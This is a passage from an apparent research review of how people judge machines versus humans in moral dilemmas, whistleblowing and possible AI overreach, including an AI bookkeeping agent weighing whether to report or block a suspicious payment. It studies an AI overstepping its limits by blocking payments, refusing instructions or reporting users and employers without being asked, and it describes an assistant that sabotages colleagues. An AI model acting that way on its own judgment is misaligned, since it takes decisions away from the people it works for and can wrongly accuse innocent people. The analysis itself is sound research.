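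The finding about experience is a problem for the idea that readers excuse the man because they can imagine his feelings. If feelings provide the excuse, people should judge a machine that has them more like a human. The first library experiment in the sea-rescue series had a different result, since people's judgments of the human were closer to their judgments of the simple drone than to those of the android that could think for itself. But that experiment varied the machine's shape along with its ability to think, and the scenarios about Alice mostly leave little room for excusing someone because of anguish.

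### The engineers whom the story leaves out

The standard mine story never mentions who built the robot. Chen and Xie propose that differences between judgments of humans and machines may depend on this omission. A real machine's behaviour results from its designers' choices. Chen and Xie reason that if readers had those choices in mind, they might judge the machine more as they judge a human, or even the same way.

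They tested this with 1,002 American adults and four versions of the story. The first was about a repairman, the second about a robot with no mention of its makers, and the third about a robot that the company's engineers had programmed. The fourth was also about a robot the engineers had programmed, but the questions were about what the engineers may and should program it to do.

| Who is judged | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert the train |
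|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers reduced the share of people who said the robot should divert the train by about 10 percentage points (p = .008), though a clear majority still said so. But it did not bring judgments of the robot closer to judgments of the repairman. Without any mention of the engineers, the same share of people found it permissible for each to divert the train, and mentioning them created a gap of about 9 points (p = .027). The experiment therefore shows that reminding people of a robot's makers changes their judgments, but not that people treat robots and humans differently because the makers are left out.

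Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the change. People may object to programming a robot to sacrifice one person because it turns a tragic exception into a standing rule for every future case. Or they may object to leaving such a decision to a machine at all. A language model sorted the participants' written explanations by theme. Among those who read about the programmed robot, 12.4% objected that robots should not make life-or-death decisions, compared with 7.6% of those whose story did not mention the engineers. This slightly supports the second reason, but the difference is small and the analysis was exploratory.

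The experiment did not measure blame, because participants never learned what the agent decided. But if readers who know about the engineers are less convinced that the robot should divert the train, they would presumably see standing by as less of a failure and blame the robot less for it. Part of the extra blame that the robot receives in the usual story would then depend on the story leaving out the engineers.

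Leaving out the company and its engineers could also increase the robot's blame more directly. Readers who think a company or its engineers share responsibility can divide the blame, but the mine story gives them only the robot to blame. Kneer and Stuart found signs of such a division in their story about the farm robot. Readers judged the company that owned it to have acted more wrongly when the robot was simple than when it was more sophisticated. They also tended to blame the company more when the robot was simple, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

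However, if people blame the robot more because there is no one else to blame, they should blame it more for intervening as well as for standing by. In the 2021 chute story, people blamed it more only for standing by.

The written explanations also suggest one reason people may excuse the human bystander more readily. Of those who read about the repairman, 14.2% distinguished between killing someone and allowing deaths to happen, compared with 7.2% of those who read about the robot, whether or not the story mentioned its engineers. One participant wrote that if the repairman does not intervene, he can't be held responsible for the four deaths.

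With about 250 people in each group, a difference this large between the repairman and the robot would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. The result needs confirmation, because the researchers had not planned this comparison and a language model did the sorting. But it suggests that people may blame the man less because they more readily accept "he didn't do anything" as a defence for a human than for a machine. This would explain why the difference in blame in the chute story is limited to inaction, and it doesn't require readers to imagine how the man feels.

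### How to tell the explanations apart

The evidence best fits the idea that people excuse the man's inaction more readily, but it is unclear whether they do so because they imagine his reluctance or because they believe letting people die is less serious for a human than for a machine. Neither reason explains why the difference disappears in the footbridge case. The American data fit poorly with the claims that people generally demand that robots save the greater number and that they judge machines mainly by results. Readers may expect a robot to intervene because that is its job, or mentioning the engineers may change how much they blame it.

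A single experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Participants would read about a repairman or a robot that left the train on its course, then rate the agent's blame. Some would read the usual story, and the rest a version with one change. The table shows what should happen to the extra blame placed on the robot if each explanation is right.

| Explanation | Change to the story | Expected result |
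|---|---|---|
| Readers imagine a better reason for the man | Both agents give the same reason for holding back | The extra blame shrinks or disappears |
| Readers think the robot has a stronger duty to intervene | The mine's rules give both agents the same duty to divert a runaway train | The extra blame shrinks or disappears |
| Readers judge the robot by results | The train stops by itself and nobody dies | The extra blame disappears |
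| Readers overlook the people behind the robot | Engineers programmed the robot to leave the switch alone, and a manager trained the man to do so | The extra blame shrinks, and readers blame the engineers |

The reason the agents give would need to be chosen carefully. Readers may not believe a robot that says it was horrified at the thought of killing someone, but they might accept that it had no right to choose who dies. If the appeal to rights removed the extra blame and the appeal to horror did not, readers would probably be doubting the robot's feelings rather than rejecting every justification from a machine.

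If the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 350 readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change to the story that removes the difference completely. The ten versions described here would therefore need about 3,500 readers, plus replacements for those who refuse to blame a robot. Detecting a change that only halves the difference would take four times as many.

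## How do people judge a machine that reports wrongdoing?

A machine that detects wrongdoing can report it to someone instead of intervening itself or doing nothing. For example, a home assistant could call the police about its owner, or an accounting system could alert a regulator to fraud by the company that runs it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests have already shown that language models can make such reports without a user asking them to.

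No known experiment compares how people judge a machine and a human for reporting someone, or for failing to do so. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from research on robots that reveal private information and on machines that are disloyal or disobedient, and from polls about what AI companies should tell the police.

### Whose secrets does a machine keep?

Slavkovik and colleagues use Jubb's definition of whistleblowing, which covers only people with privileged access to an organisation's information. A whistleblower chooses, without being obliged, to disclose serious wrongdoing to an outside body that could correct it. The disclosure breaks a duty of secrecy for the sake of the public.

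An employee usually owes that duty to one organisation, but an AI system answers to at least two parties. The producer built it and can inspect and change it, while the user gives it tasks but can't inspect it. The system may know secrets about both.

For reports about the user, Slavkovik and colleagues start from something like the confidentiality between doctor and patient, which has exceptions. They discuss two examples from earlier work: a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack, and a smart house that detects marijuana smoke from a teenager's room and calls the police. Reporting breaches confidentiality in both cases, but in the first it could save many lives. Even then, according to the work they cite, it is unclear what the machine should do. Slavkovik and colleagues themselves favour very strong protection of privacy in the home.

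Some researchers use the word "whistleblowing" only for a machine's reports about its producer. Their main example is software that records whether visitors to a website agree to data collection. If the site collected data from visitors who had refused, the software would first alert the company, then an auditor, and finally users and regulators.

A report can also be loyal to one party and disloyal to another. Wright, Collins and Cameron (2022), in *When Robots Interact with Groups, Where Does the Trust Reside?*, imagine a workplace robot that overhears its co-workers discussing a chance to unionise. It could tell the boss, though nobody has done anything wrong. The boss may think the robot is doing its job, while the workers may feel that a member of their team has informed on them. An experiment on reporting would therefore have to make clear whose machine it is, because participants might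 otherwise disagree about that rather than about the report.

### Robots that reveal private information

The closest experiments are about robots that disclose private information. In *What should a robot disclose about me?*, participants watched an animated film about David, an older man who lives alone with a social robot called Natsu. They then read short scenarios in which the robot could get David help by telling another person something about him. In one, David has lost an object and the robot can't move around to look for it, so it asks a visiting friend. But naming the object would reveal something about David's health.

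Participants chose the most appropriate behaviour from options that revealed different amounts of information. The other person was a family member, a friend or somebody David hardly knew. Participants' answers depended on this relationship, the kind of information, the benefit they expected and their general attitude to privacy.

People therefore seem to judge a disclosure partly by who receives it and what good it will do. This should matter for reports of wrongdoing too, since telling a relative is different from telling the police. But David has done nothing wrong and gains from the disclosure, while a report of wrongdoing usually harms the person it is about. So people could accept everything Natsu says and still object to a robot that informs on its owner.

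Hedaoo, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied a less helpful kind of disclosure, by a café robot that uses customers' data in conversation. They wrote 288 versions of a script and showed them to 4,608 people online, an average of 16 people per version. Attitudes to the robot depended on where the data came from, whether the robot used it positively or negatively, and who the robot was talking to. Participants may have been more tolerant because the privacy lost was a fictional customer's and not their own.

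In an office setting, *Service robots and artificial morality* found that people rated a robot less favourably when it violated human privacy. They considered it less moral, which seemed to make them see it as less human, and seeing it as less human went with a lower overall rating. The paper interprets this as evidence that humanlike robots provoke the same reactions as humans, since one would expect people to react similarly to a nosy colleague. That expectation is reasonable, but without a comparison to an actual human, the result can't show whether people would judge a person more or less harshly than the robot.

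### What Canadians want AI companies to report

In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, made AI companies' reporting of users a public issue in Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account seven months earlier but had not alerted the authorities, because the account did not meet the company's threshold of "credible and imminent planning" of serious violence.

The Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) reports a survey that asked 4,005 Canadian adults whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics with a chatbot. Of these adults, 32% said yes even if the activity is only potentially illegal, 45% said yes if it is illegal, 9% said no and 15% were unsure. Support for reporting even potentially illegal activity was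 higher among people aged 55 and over (43% of men and 46% of women) than among those under 35 (17% of men and 25% of women).

About three quarters of respondents want some duty to report, but the largest group wants it only where the activity is illegal. That condition is hard to apply because a company reading a conversation seldom knows whether it has found a crime, a fantasy or a plot for a novel, and investigators can often settle this only after somebody has made a report. Many respondents may therefore be asking for more certainty than the company will have.

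The question also referred to "situations like this", after a case in which the company stayed silent and people died. Respondents who knew the outcome may have found the warning signs clearer than they looked at the time. The same people might answer differently after reading about a family that police searched because of a chatbot's mistake.

The Logic (2026), a Canadian news outlet, surveyed its subscribers and found that 77% supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence. Nearly all respondents had reservations about trusting these companies to protect their privacy. Subscribers to one publication don't represent the public, but their answers show that people can want a company to report threats even if they don't fully trust it.

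Both surveys concern a legal duty for companies, whose staff can review a conversation before calling the police. Someone who supports such a duty may still object to a chatbot that contacts the police on its own. Neither survey covered who deserved blame for the silence before the shooting.

### Do people think a machine can betray anyone?

People disagree about human whistleblowers. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance, is a hero to some and a traitor to others. Admirers think whistleblowers sacrifice their own interests for the greater good, while critics think they betray their colleagues for personal gain. Because the act fits both descriptions, people tend to interpret it by attributing a motive.

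The seriousness of the wrong also matters, at least when people decide whether to blow the whistle themselves. In laboratory games, the more unethical an instruction is, the more willing people are to pay to expose it. When they expect others to judge them, they become more likely to speak up if the public knows about the harm and less likely if it doesn't, apparently because they expect approval only when others know about the harm.

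Critics have less reason to suspect a machine's motives, because it has no career to advance or grudge to settle. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a post by researchers who study how people evaluate others, suggests that we may read loyalty or hostility into a human's judgment in ways we do not yet with a machine's. But a machine also gives up nothing when it reports its owner. If people admire whistleblowers partly for risking their jobs, they should admire a machine less for the same report.

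Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, tested whether people see disloyalty and disobedience in machines. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts wrongs into six kinds, including betrayal of a group, subversion of an authority, and oppression. They rewrote short descriptions of humans committing each kind of wrong to make machines the actors. In one betrayal scenario, a robotic mascot boos its own school's team, and in one subversion scenario, a robot turns its back while its user questions its work. Participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, then said which kind of wrong it was, if any.

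In the first study, 135 Americans judged the machines, and Maninger and Shank compared their answers with older data about the original human scenarios. In the second, 281 people judged either the machines or humans in closely matched scenarios. The table shows how many put the behaviour in the intended category.

| Intended category | Human, Study 1 | Machine, Study 1 | Human, Study 2 | Machine, Study 2 |
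|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversion | 71.3% | 18.9% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Betrayal | 67.0% | 35.6% | 49.0% | 44.1% |
| Oppression | 63.0% | 47.8% | 52.7% | 34.4% |

The difference between judgments of the machine and the human is large for subversion in both studies. In the first, 43.3% saw nothing morally wrong in the machine's subversive behaviour, compared with 19.8% for the human. The difference for betrayal shrank from 31 percentage points to 5 once the scenarios matched, and was no longer significant. The first betrayal result therefore probably came from changes in the scenarios or from the different participants. People seem reluctant to say that a machine has subverted an authority, but there is little evidence of a similar reluctance to say it has betrayed a group.

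Even the result for subversion may be partly due to the wording. In the second study, the human turns away from a *boss*, but the robot turns away from its *user*. Participants may have seen less subversion in the robot because a user has less authority than a boss. Maninger and Shank also dropped a subversion scenario that did not work, which left only this one and one about turning up the television while somebody talks about his military service. Both are closer to rudeness than to reporting an employer to a regulator.

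In the second study, wrongness ratings differed much less than the categories did. On a five-point scale, subversive behaviour had an average wrongness rating of 2.66 for machines and 3.11 for humans, and the ratings for betrayal did not detectably differ. Maninger and Shank found that people blamed machines less than humans across all six kinds of wrong. This fits the drone story, in which people blamed a machine less than a pilot for cancelling a strike that superiors had approved.

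Other evidence suggests that the kind of agent matters less. When people watch videos of a robot or a woman answering moral dilemmas, they rate disloyal and disobedient answers from the robot about as badly as the same answers from the woman. When the robot or the woman is in the room, people still rate disobedient answers worse than obedient ones, but they rate disloyal answers no worse than loyal ones. Saying what one would do in a dilemma is also much milder than informing on someone.

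People may object to a machine's disloyalty without describing it as disloyalty. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) includes a scenario intended as a betrayal, in which an AI suddenly reveals after many years that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. No participants talked about loyalty to the person. Those who thought the behaviour was bad mostly objected to the lack of consent or were unsure how the AI was using the data. Those who thought it was good said the AI was following instructions and doing its job, and five people said the user should have known better.

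*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also collected the values that people want from AI. 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, but loyalty came up only twice. People may not think to ask for loyalty because they assume that a product they use will not work against them, so this result doesn't show that they would tolerate a disloyal assistant.

These findings suggest that people who dislike a machine's report may object to surveillance more than to disloyalty. If so, asking participants only whether the machine was "disloyal" would miss much of their objection.

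### How a report differs from throwing a switch

In the mine experiments, people put extra blame on a robot that stood by, but reporting wrongdoing differs from throwing a switch in ways that could strengthen or cancel this effect. The table shows how four of these differences should affect blame. All the entries are inferences that have not been tested directly.

| Feature of a report | Blame for reporting | Blame for silence | Machine compared with human |
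|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks a confidence | Higher | Lower | Less blame for reporting an employer, perhaps more for reporting a user |
| It rests on uncertain evidence | Higher | Lower | Smaller difference in blame for silence |
| It hands the decision to others | Lower | Higher | Weaker objection to the machine's report |
| It can accuse an innocent person | Higher | Lower | Unclear |

Nobody in the mine has told the agent a secret, whereas an employee who reports a colleague breaks a confidence and may also seem disloyal. If people are less likely to see a machine as defying its superiors, they should blame it less for reporting its employer. A machine that reports its user is more open to blame, because it may hear things in a home or a private conversation that no colleague would hear.

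The agent at the switch knows what will happen, but an agent that suspects fraud can be wrong, and being unsure is a good reason for keeping quiet. Unlike horror at killing someone, this excuse does not depend on human feelings, so it should also work for a machine. But people may be less willing to accept it if they imagine that a machine sees everything and calculates exactly.

A machine that throws the switch decides who dies, whereas one that reports to a compliance department only gets someone to look into the matter, so people should find reporting less presumptuous. In the life-support experiments, people objected less when an AI made a recommendation and a human doctor made the decision, though some of the objection remained. But if reporting is such a small step, silence is harder to defend. In the closest parallel, a robot advising a repairman got more blame than a human adviser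 for recommending inaction, at least from people willing to blame a robot.

How much a report leaves for others to decide depends on who receives it. A compliance officer can read the file and close it, but a call to the police may bring officers to the door before anyone has checked the facts.

A false report harms an innocent person and saves nobody, whereas the death of the single miner, who is also innocent, saves four people. Slavkovik and colleagues propose safeguards for reports about a producer, including a check that the accusation is coherent and that reliable evidence does not contradict it. A false accusation can still pass if there is no good evidence either way.

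A machine that is rarely wrong may also make many false reports because it checks so many conversations, whereas a person might report a neighbour only once in a lifetime. As an invented example, suppose a system reads a million conversations, 100 of which contain a real plan for violence. If it reports 90% of the real plans and one in a thousand of the other conversations, it will make 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones.

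It is hard to predict whether people would blame a machine more than a human for a false report. The sea-rescue experiments gave tentative evidence that people care even more about protecting the innocent when the rescuer is a robot, which suggests they would blame the machine more. But they may instead blame the company that set the machine to watch for crimes, just as the debate after Tumbler Ridge focused on OpenAI's decision.

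An employee who says nothing may also be afraid of losing her job, and many people will accept that as an excuse, but a machine has no job to lose. The extra blame for a robot that stands by is therefore most likely to reappear when the danger is serious and the evidence is strong, because neither agent can then plead doubt, but the human can still plead fear. But people will probably blame the smart house that smells marijuana more if it calls the police than if it keeps quiet.

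## Which AI responses will the public regard as overreach?

An AI response is overreach if people think the system had no right to make it. People may object to a machine making the decision at all. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this objection, in which participants usually wanted a human to decide. A designer who relied only on the mine studies might expect too few complaints about overreach, since readers in those studies blame a robot a few points more than a human for standing by.

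### Who should decide?

In most of these studies, people in the United States and Canada read about a serious decision that either a human or a computer system had to make. They rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for that person or system to make such decisions, whether that person or system should make them, and whether they would forbid it from doing so. Bigman and Gray averaged the answers into a permissibility score, with higher scores meaning that people found it more acceptable for that person or system to decide.

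| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Risky surgery, with the decider's success rate given | 2.94 | 2.49 |

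The surgery is for a boy called Jason, who was hit by a car and will probably be paralysed. The operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time.

The machine scored below the midpoint of 3 in every row, and the human did in three of them, so some of the disapproval may apply to anyone who makes such a decision. Still, the machine scored about 0.4 to 1.6 standard deviations below the human. The extra blame for a robot's inaction is only about 0.3 standard deviations. This comparison is rough because the measures differ, but people seem to care much more about who decides.

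The wording of the scenarios explains little of the gap between ratings of the computer and the human. The first surgery and missile studies described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having plenty of it. When Bigman and Gray repeated the missile study without these descriptions, the computer still scored 1.12 points below the officer, compared with 1.28 before. The computer also scored 0.72 points below the doctor even when the patient recovered, so people don't object only because they expect a machine to choose badly.

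Bigman and Gray think that people object partly because a machine seems to lack a complete mind. In the parole study, participants rated the computer's capacity to think and plan at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for a human committee. They rated its capacity to feel at 1.2, compared with 3.7. These ratings accounted statistically for part of the difference in how permissible participants found it for the computer or the committee to decide. But people who dislike the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its mind lower for that reason.

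Having the machine express emotions did not clearly raise its permissibility score. In another study, 240 people heard the surgery computer speak, either in a flat voice while saying it had no emotions or in an expressive voice while saying it had them. The expressive computer scored 2.43 and the flat one 2.29, a difference that chance could easily produce. This was a weak test, because listeners rated even the expressive computer's capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5.

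People preferred having the computer advise the doctor to having it make the decision. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from the computer.

A good track record helped the computer only when people compared it directly with a doctor. When both had succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer had succeeded 95% of the time, 72% chose it. Other participants rated only the doctor or only the computer, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. They did not find a computer with a 95% success rate detectably more acceptable than one with a 75% rate. They rated the 95% computer slightly below a doctor with an average record (2.63 against 2.94, p = .067).

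### Objecting to the decider and blaming it anyway

A parent may think that a fourteen-year-old shouldn't be the only lifeguard at a swimming pool, but will still blame him if he watches a child drown and does nothing. Whether he should have had the job is a separate question from what he should have done once he had it.

Bigman and Gray asked mainly whether a machine should make the decision, and their permissibility score measures this. In the mine story, the decision already falls to the robot because nobody else can reach the switch in time. Readers have to judge what the robot does, and they hold it to much the same norms as a man. When Chen and Xie asked about permissibility, they were asking whether the train could be diverted, not who should decide.

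Some people object to a robot making the choice at all, whichever option it picks. One of Chen and Xie's participants wrote of the robot that "someone will die, but it should not be its choice". Few others raised this objection unprompted, so the aversion to machines making moral decisions that Bigman and Gray measured may come to mind mostly when people are asked about it.

The two lines of research also exclude different people. Bigman and Gray excluded only participants who failed questions about the story. Most of the mine studies exclude anyone who refuses to treat a robot as a target of blame. A participant who thinks that no robot should decide who lives could therefore lower the machine's score in Bigman and Gray's data but be excluded from the analysis in a mine study.

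Bigman and Gray also didn't test how people judge a machine that decides not to intervene. Whenever they told participants what the machine had decided, it had operated on Jason or fired the missile. If the computer had decided against surgery, participants might have found that just as presumptuous, or they might hardly have noticed that a machine was making a decision. The second possibility is plausible because, in the first two life-support experiments, people objected to an AI that turned off a ventilator but not to one that left it running.

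People can also think that an agent should do something they consider impermissible. Of the 333 people in Chen and Xie's experiment who called it impermissible to divert the train, 89 still said the agent should divert it. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma, the duty to save lives may override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. So people may welcome the result of an AI system's action and still think the system overstepped.

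### An AI bookkeeper that finds apparent fraud

Suppose a manufacturing firm uses an AI agent to keep its books. On Friday afternoon, the accounts manager tells the agent to pay the week's invoices. One of them is for $48,000, just below the amount that requires a director's signature. According to the firm's records, the supplier's bank account belongs to the purchasing manager. This looks like fraud, but there may be an innocent reason, such as a side business that the directors know about. The table shows six things the agent could do.

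| Response | What happens to the payment | Who learns of the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | It goes out on Friday | Nobody |
| Voice concern | It waits for the accounts manager's answer | The accounts manager |
| Refuse | It goes out only if the accounts manager makes it herself | The accounts manager |
| Tell someone inside the firm | It goes out unless that person stops it | A director or an internal auditor |
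| Report outside the firm | It goes out unless somebody steps in | The police or a regulator |
| Block the payment | It does not go out, even if the accounts manager tries to make it | Anyone who tries to make it |

No known experiment uses a case like this, so the predictions are inferences, and some are much shakier than others.

**Carrying on** loosely resembles leaving the switch alone, which would suggest slightly more blame for the agent than for a human bookkeeper. But the robot in the mine does nothing, while the bookkeeping agent sends the money itself. Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story is closer, because its machine also knowingly does harm during its ordinary work. How much readers blamed that machine depended heavily on what it knew, so an agent that notes the matching bank account in its log and pays anyway should get much more blame than one that never notices. In both cases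 people would complain that the agent did too little, so this response is not overreach.

**Voicing concern** has the best support. Of Bigman and Gray's 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, so the true share is probably between 55% and 73%. In the advice experiment, people trusted a robot more when it recommended switching the train than when it recommended leaving it alone. Both findings are indirect, because the human in those stories expects advice and the accounts manager has not asked for any. Unrequested advice may irritate people, especially if the agent queries forty invoices every Friday, but they have little reason to call it overreach because the accounts manager still decides.

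The experiments on the nurse and the drone bear indirectly on **refusing**. People judged a machine no more harshly than a human for defying an order when doing so spared somebody. Here, refusing protects the firm's money and may leave an honest supplier unpaid, so the agent may get less sympathy. But the accounts manager can still make the payment herself, and most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a human to have the final say. Refusing will therefore probably seem like overreach only if people think the agent's reasons are trivial. The experiments don't show how good the reasons have to be.

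**Telling someone inside the firm** could look very different to different people. A director may think the agent is doing its job, while the accounts manager may feel that it has gone behind her back. In the experiment on the home robot that shared David's private information, people's views depended partly on who received it. By analogy, a message to an internal auditor, whose job is to receive such reports, should draw fewer objections than one to a colleague who happens to be free. But that robot was helping David, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would object here.

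There is hardly any evidence about **reporting outside the firm**. The Canadian poll on reporting by AI companies doesn't show how people would react to an agent that emails a regulator about an invoice. People seem likely to object if the agent hasn't asked anyone at the firm for an explanation, because a ten-minute conversation might have cleared the purchasing manager.

**Blocking the payment** is the response most like throwing the switch, so the mine studies suggest that people would blame an agent that let the payment through. But an agent that blocks the payment makes the decision alone, and only 4 of Bigman and Gray's 100 participants wanted a machine to do that. The aversion to machines deciding alone is a larger effect than the blame for inaction, so blocking is more likely to seem like overreach than refusing is.

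Two features of the case could soften that reaction. First, the firm can release a blocked payment on Monday, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. None of these experiments varied whether a decision was reversible. Second, the firm may have given permission in advance. If its directors have switched on a rule that holds payments like this one, the agent is following their instructions. Card companies' automated systems stop suspicious payments every day, and most customers put up with it, presumably because they know the system exists and can phone someone to release the money.

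The six responses don't form a simple scale from mild to drastic. Blocking the payment takes a decision away from the accounts manager but need not damage anyone's reputation. Reporting outside the firm leaves her free to pay, but it could ruin an innocent purchasing manager. The two managers may well disagree about which is the worse overreach.

### From stories to deployed systems

Unlike the robot in the mine, the bookkeeping agent has to act on a suspicion. Most people will judge it after learning whether the suspicion was right, and this could change their verdict. In one of Bigman and Gray's missile studies, the same decision to strike either killed the terrorist with only minor injuries to bystanders or missed him and killed four children. Averaged over the officer and the computer, the permissibility rating was 3.08 after the good outcome and 2.37 after the bad one. Whether people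 see a blocked payment as prudent or presumptuous could therefore depend on whether the supplier turns out to be a fraud.

People would probably still object to a machine making the decision even if it turned out well, since the gap between how people judged the officer and the computer did not detectably depend on the outcome.

The stakes are also much lower in the bookkeeping case. Bigman and Gray chose to study grave decisions, mostly about life and death, and they leave open how far the aversion extends to other decisions. When money is at stake, people may care less whether a human decides, and they may blame the agent less for doing nothing. If both reactions weaken, it is unclear which would matter more.

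Judgments of overreach may differ most between onlookers and users. Bigman and Gray cite research by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which people wanted a self-driving car to save the greatest number of lives, but wanted it to save them if they were inside. Similarly, a newspaper reader might admire the bookkeeping agent if it exposed a fraud, while a business owner choosing software might prefer an agent that never contacts a regulator. The polls about chatbot companies don't measure this difference.

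Chen and Xie list further limits of their experiment that apply to most such studies. A written story can't reproduce a robot's appearance, its voice or how smoothly it interacts with people, all of which affect trust. This matters less for a bookkeeping agent, which users mostly know as text on a screen. A more serious limit is that Chen and Xie did not specify in their story whether the engineers wrote explicit rules for the robot or trained it on data. People may judge behaviour more strictly when it follows a rule somebody wrote than when it emerged from training and no single designer fully controlled it. Current AI agents get much of their behaviour from training.

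Chen and Xie's data offer little support for the hope that objections will fade as people get used to AI. The extra reluctance from mentioning the robot's engineers did not detectably depend on how much participants knew about AI, how often they used it or whether they had formal training in it. But using a chatbot is quite different from having an agent run one's accounts, and a single survey can't show how attitudes will change over time.

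### When people judge all AIs by one

People who think an AI system behaved badly may also think less of other AI systems. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested this with two experiments about an office assistant. In the first, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupted everyone's work, and managers scolded many employees. In the other version, the assistant followed standard procedure to install ordinary software.

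Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act morally or immorally in other situations, and how much moral concern it deserved. They also rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general on the same questions. The sabotage lowered their opinion of both the assistant and its group. Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbot and the human in how far the bad opinion spread to the group.

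In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the group was all AIs or all humans. Sabotage by the AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but sabotage by the human did not lower their opinion of humans. Manoli and colleagues think this may be because people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are much alike. Experience could explain the result equally well, because everyone has met thousands of people and one more bad colleague barely changes their view of humans, while a story about one AI may be a large part of what a reader knows about AIs.

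This spread occurred in the second experiment even though participants judged the AI more leniently than the human who did the same thing. Only the AI's misconduct affected their opinions of the wider group. Manoli and colleagues also cite thirteen experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. Those participants also generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to other humans.

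Sabotaging colleagues to get out of work is plainly misconduct, and participants in these studies didn't have to decide whether the assistant meant well. An agent that reports an innocent purchasing manager is harder to judge, and how this would affect people's opinions of other AIs is unknown. If people do think worse of other AIs as a result, other developers will share the harm to its maker's reputation, and the maker will have less reason to be careful than it should.

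### Should designers follow these intuitions?

A designer who wants an AI system to behave as people think it should must first decide which judgments to follow. In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*, Kneer and Viehoff (2025) use the term "value fork" for cases in which people apply different moral standards to a human and an AI in the same situation. For example, people prefer fairness more strongly when an AI shares out scarce resources than when a human does. Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff don't expect such differences in standard sacrificial dilemmas, because most people favour saving the greater number whether a human or an AI decides. So although people apply similar norms to robots and humans in the mine story, they may not do so in other situations.

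Chen and Xie also consider how people judge the engineers. Someone might admire a human bookkeeper who goes to the regulator, think that an AI agent should go no further than telling a director, and oppose any engineer who programs thousands of copies to do either. In the mine experiment, approval was about 8 percentage points lower for engineers who program a robot to divert the train than for a repairman who diverts it, both when people judged what they may do and when people judged what they should do. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance (p = .050 and .058). If the difference is real, people might reject the design of an agent built to do what they expect of a good employee.

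One argument for following lay intuitions is that an AI system acts on people who never chose it. The purchasing manager did not agree to have software investigate him, and it seems fair that people like him should have some say in what the software may do. A more practical argument is that employees who think an agent oversteps may switch it off or keep information from it, and then it can't detect fraud.

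Collecting people's opinions may not be enough to make a system's decisions legitimate, however. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov argue that none of three ways of aligning AI with human values gives its answers enough justification or political legitimacy on questions where people reasonably disagree. The three are gathering judgments from large numbers of people, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow a written set of principles.

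Designers also have to combine the opinions they collect. Baum and Slavkovik point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to merge many people's views, often without making this explicit. In the Canadian poll, most respondents wanted AI companies to have some duty to report users, but no single version of that duty had majority support, so a designer trying to follow public opinion would still have to choose one.

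The main argument against following these intuitions is that they change with details that shouldn't matter. People were more likely to call a man's inaction wrong if they had just judged a robot, and less likely to want a robot to intervene if the story mentioned its engineers, even though every real robot has engineers. Surveys of what the public wants may therefore partly reflect how the questionnaire was written.

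Following people's first intuitions when designing a hospital system can also do harm. Participants who saw only one decider were no more willing to let a computer decide when it succeeded 95% of the time than when it succeeded 75% of the time. The less accurate computer would fail 25 patients in a hundred, compared with 5 for the better one. People who saw both success rates side by side mostly chose the better decider, which suggests that the other participants overlooked accuracy because they had no comparison to make them think about it, rather than because they had rejected it.

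Some intuitions are less fragile. Bigman and Gray's participants preferred a human decider in driving, parole, surgery and warfare, whether the outcome was good or bad. Most chose the machine only when they compared it directly with a much less successful doctor. Designers have good reason to take that preference seriously, but much less reason to make machines intervene because a robot's inaction draws a few points of extra blame.

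This is a reason for the bookkeeping agent to raise the matter with a person before doing anything else. The directors could also decide in advance whom the agent should tell and whether it may hold a payment over a weekend. That would meet the objection to a machine deciding alone, at least for the people who run the firm, but the purchasing manager and the supplier would still have had no say.
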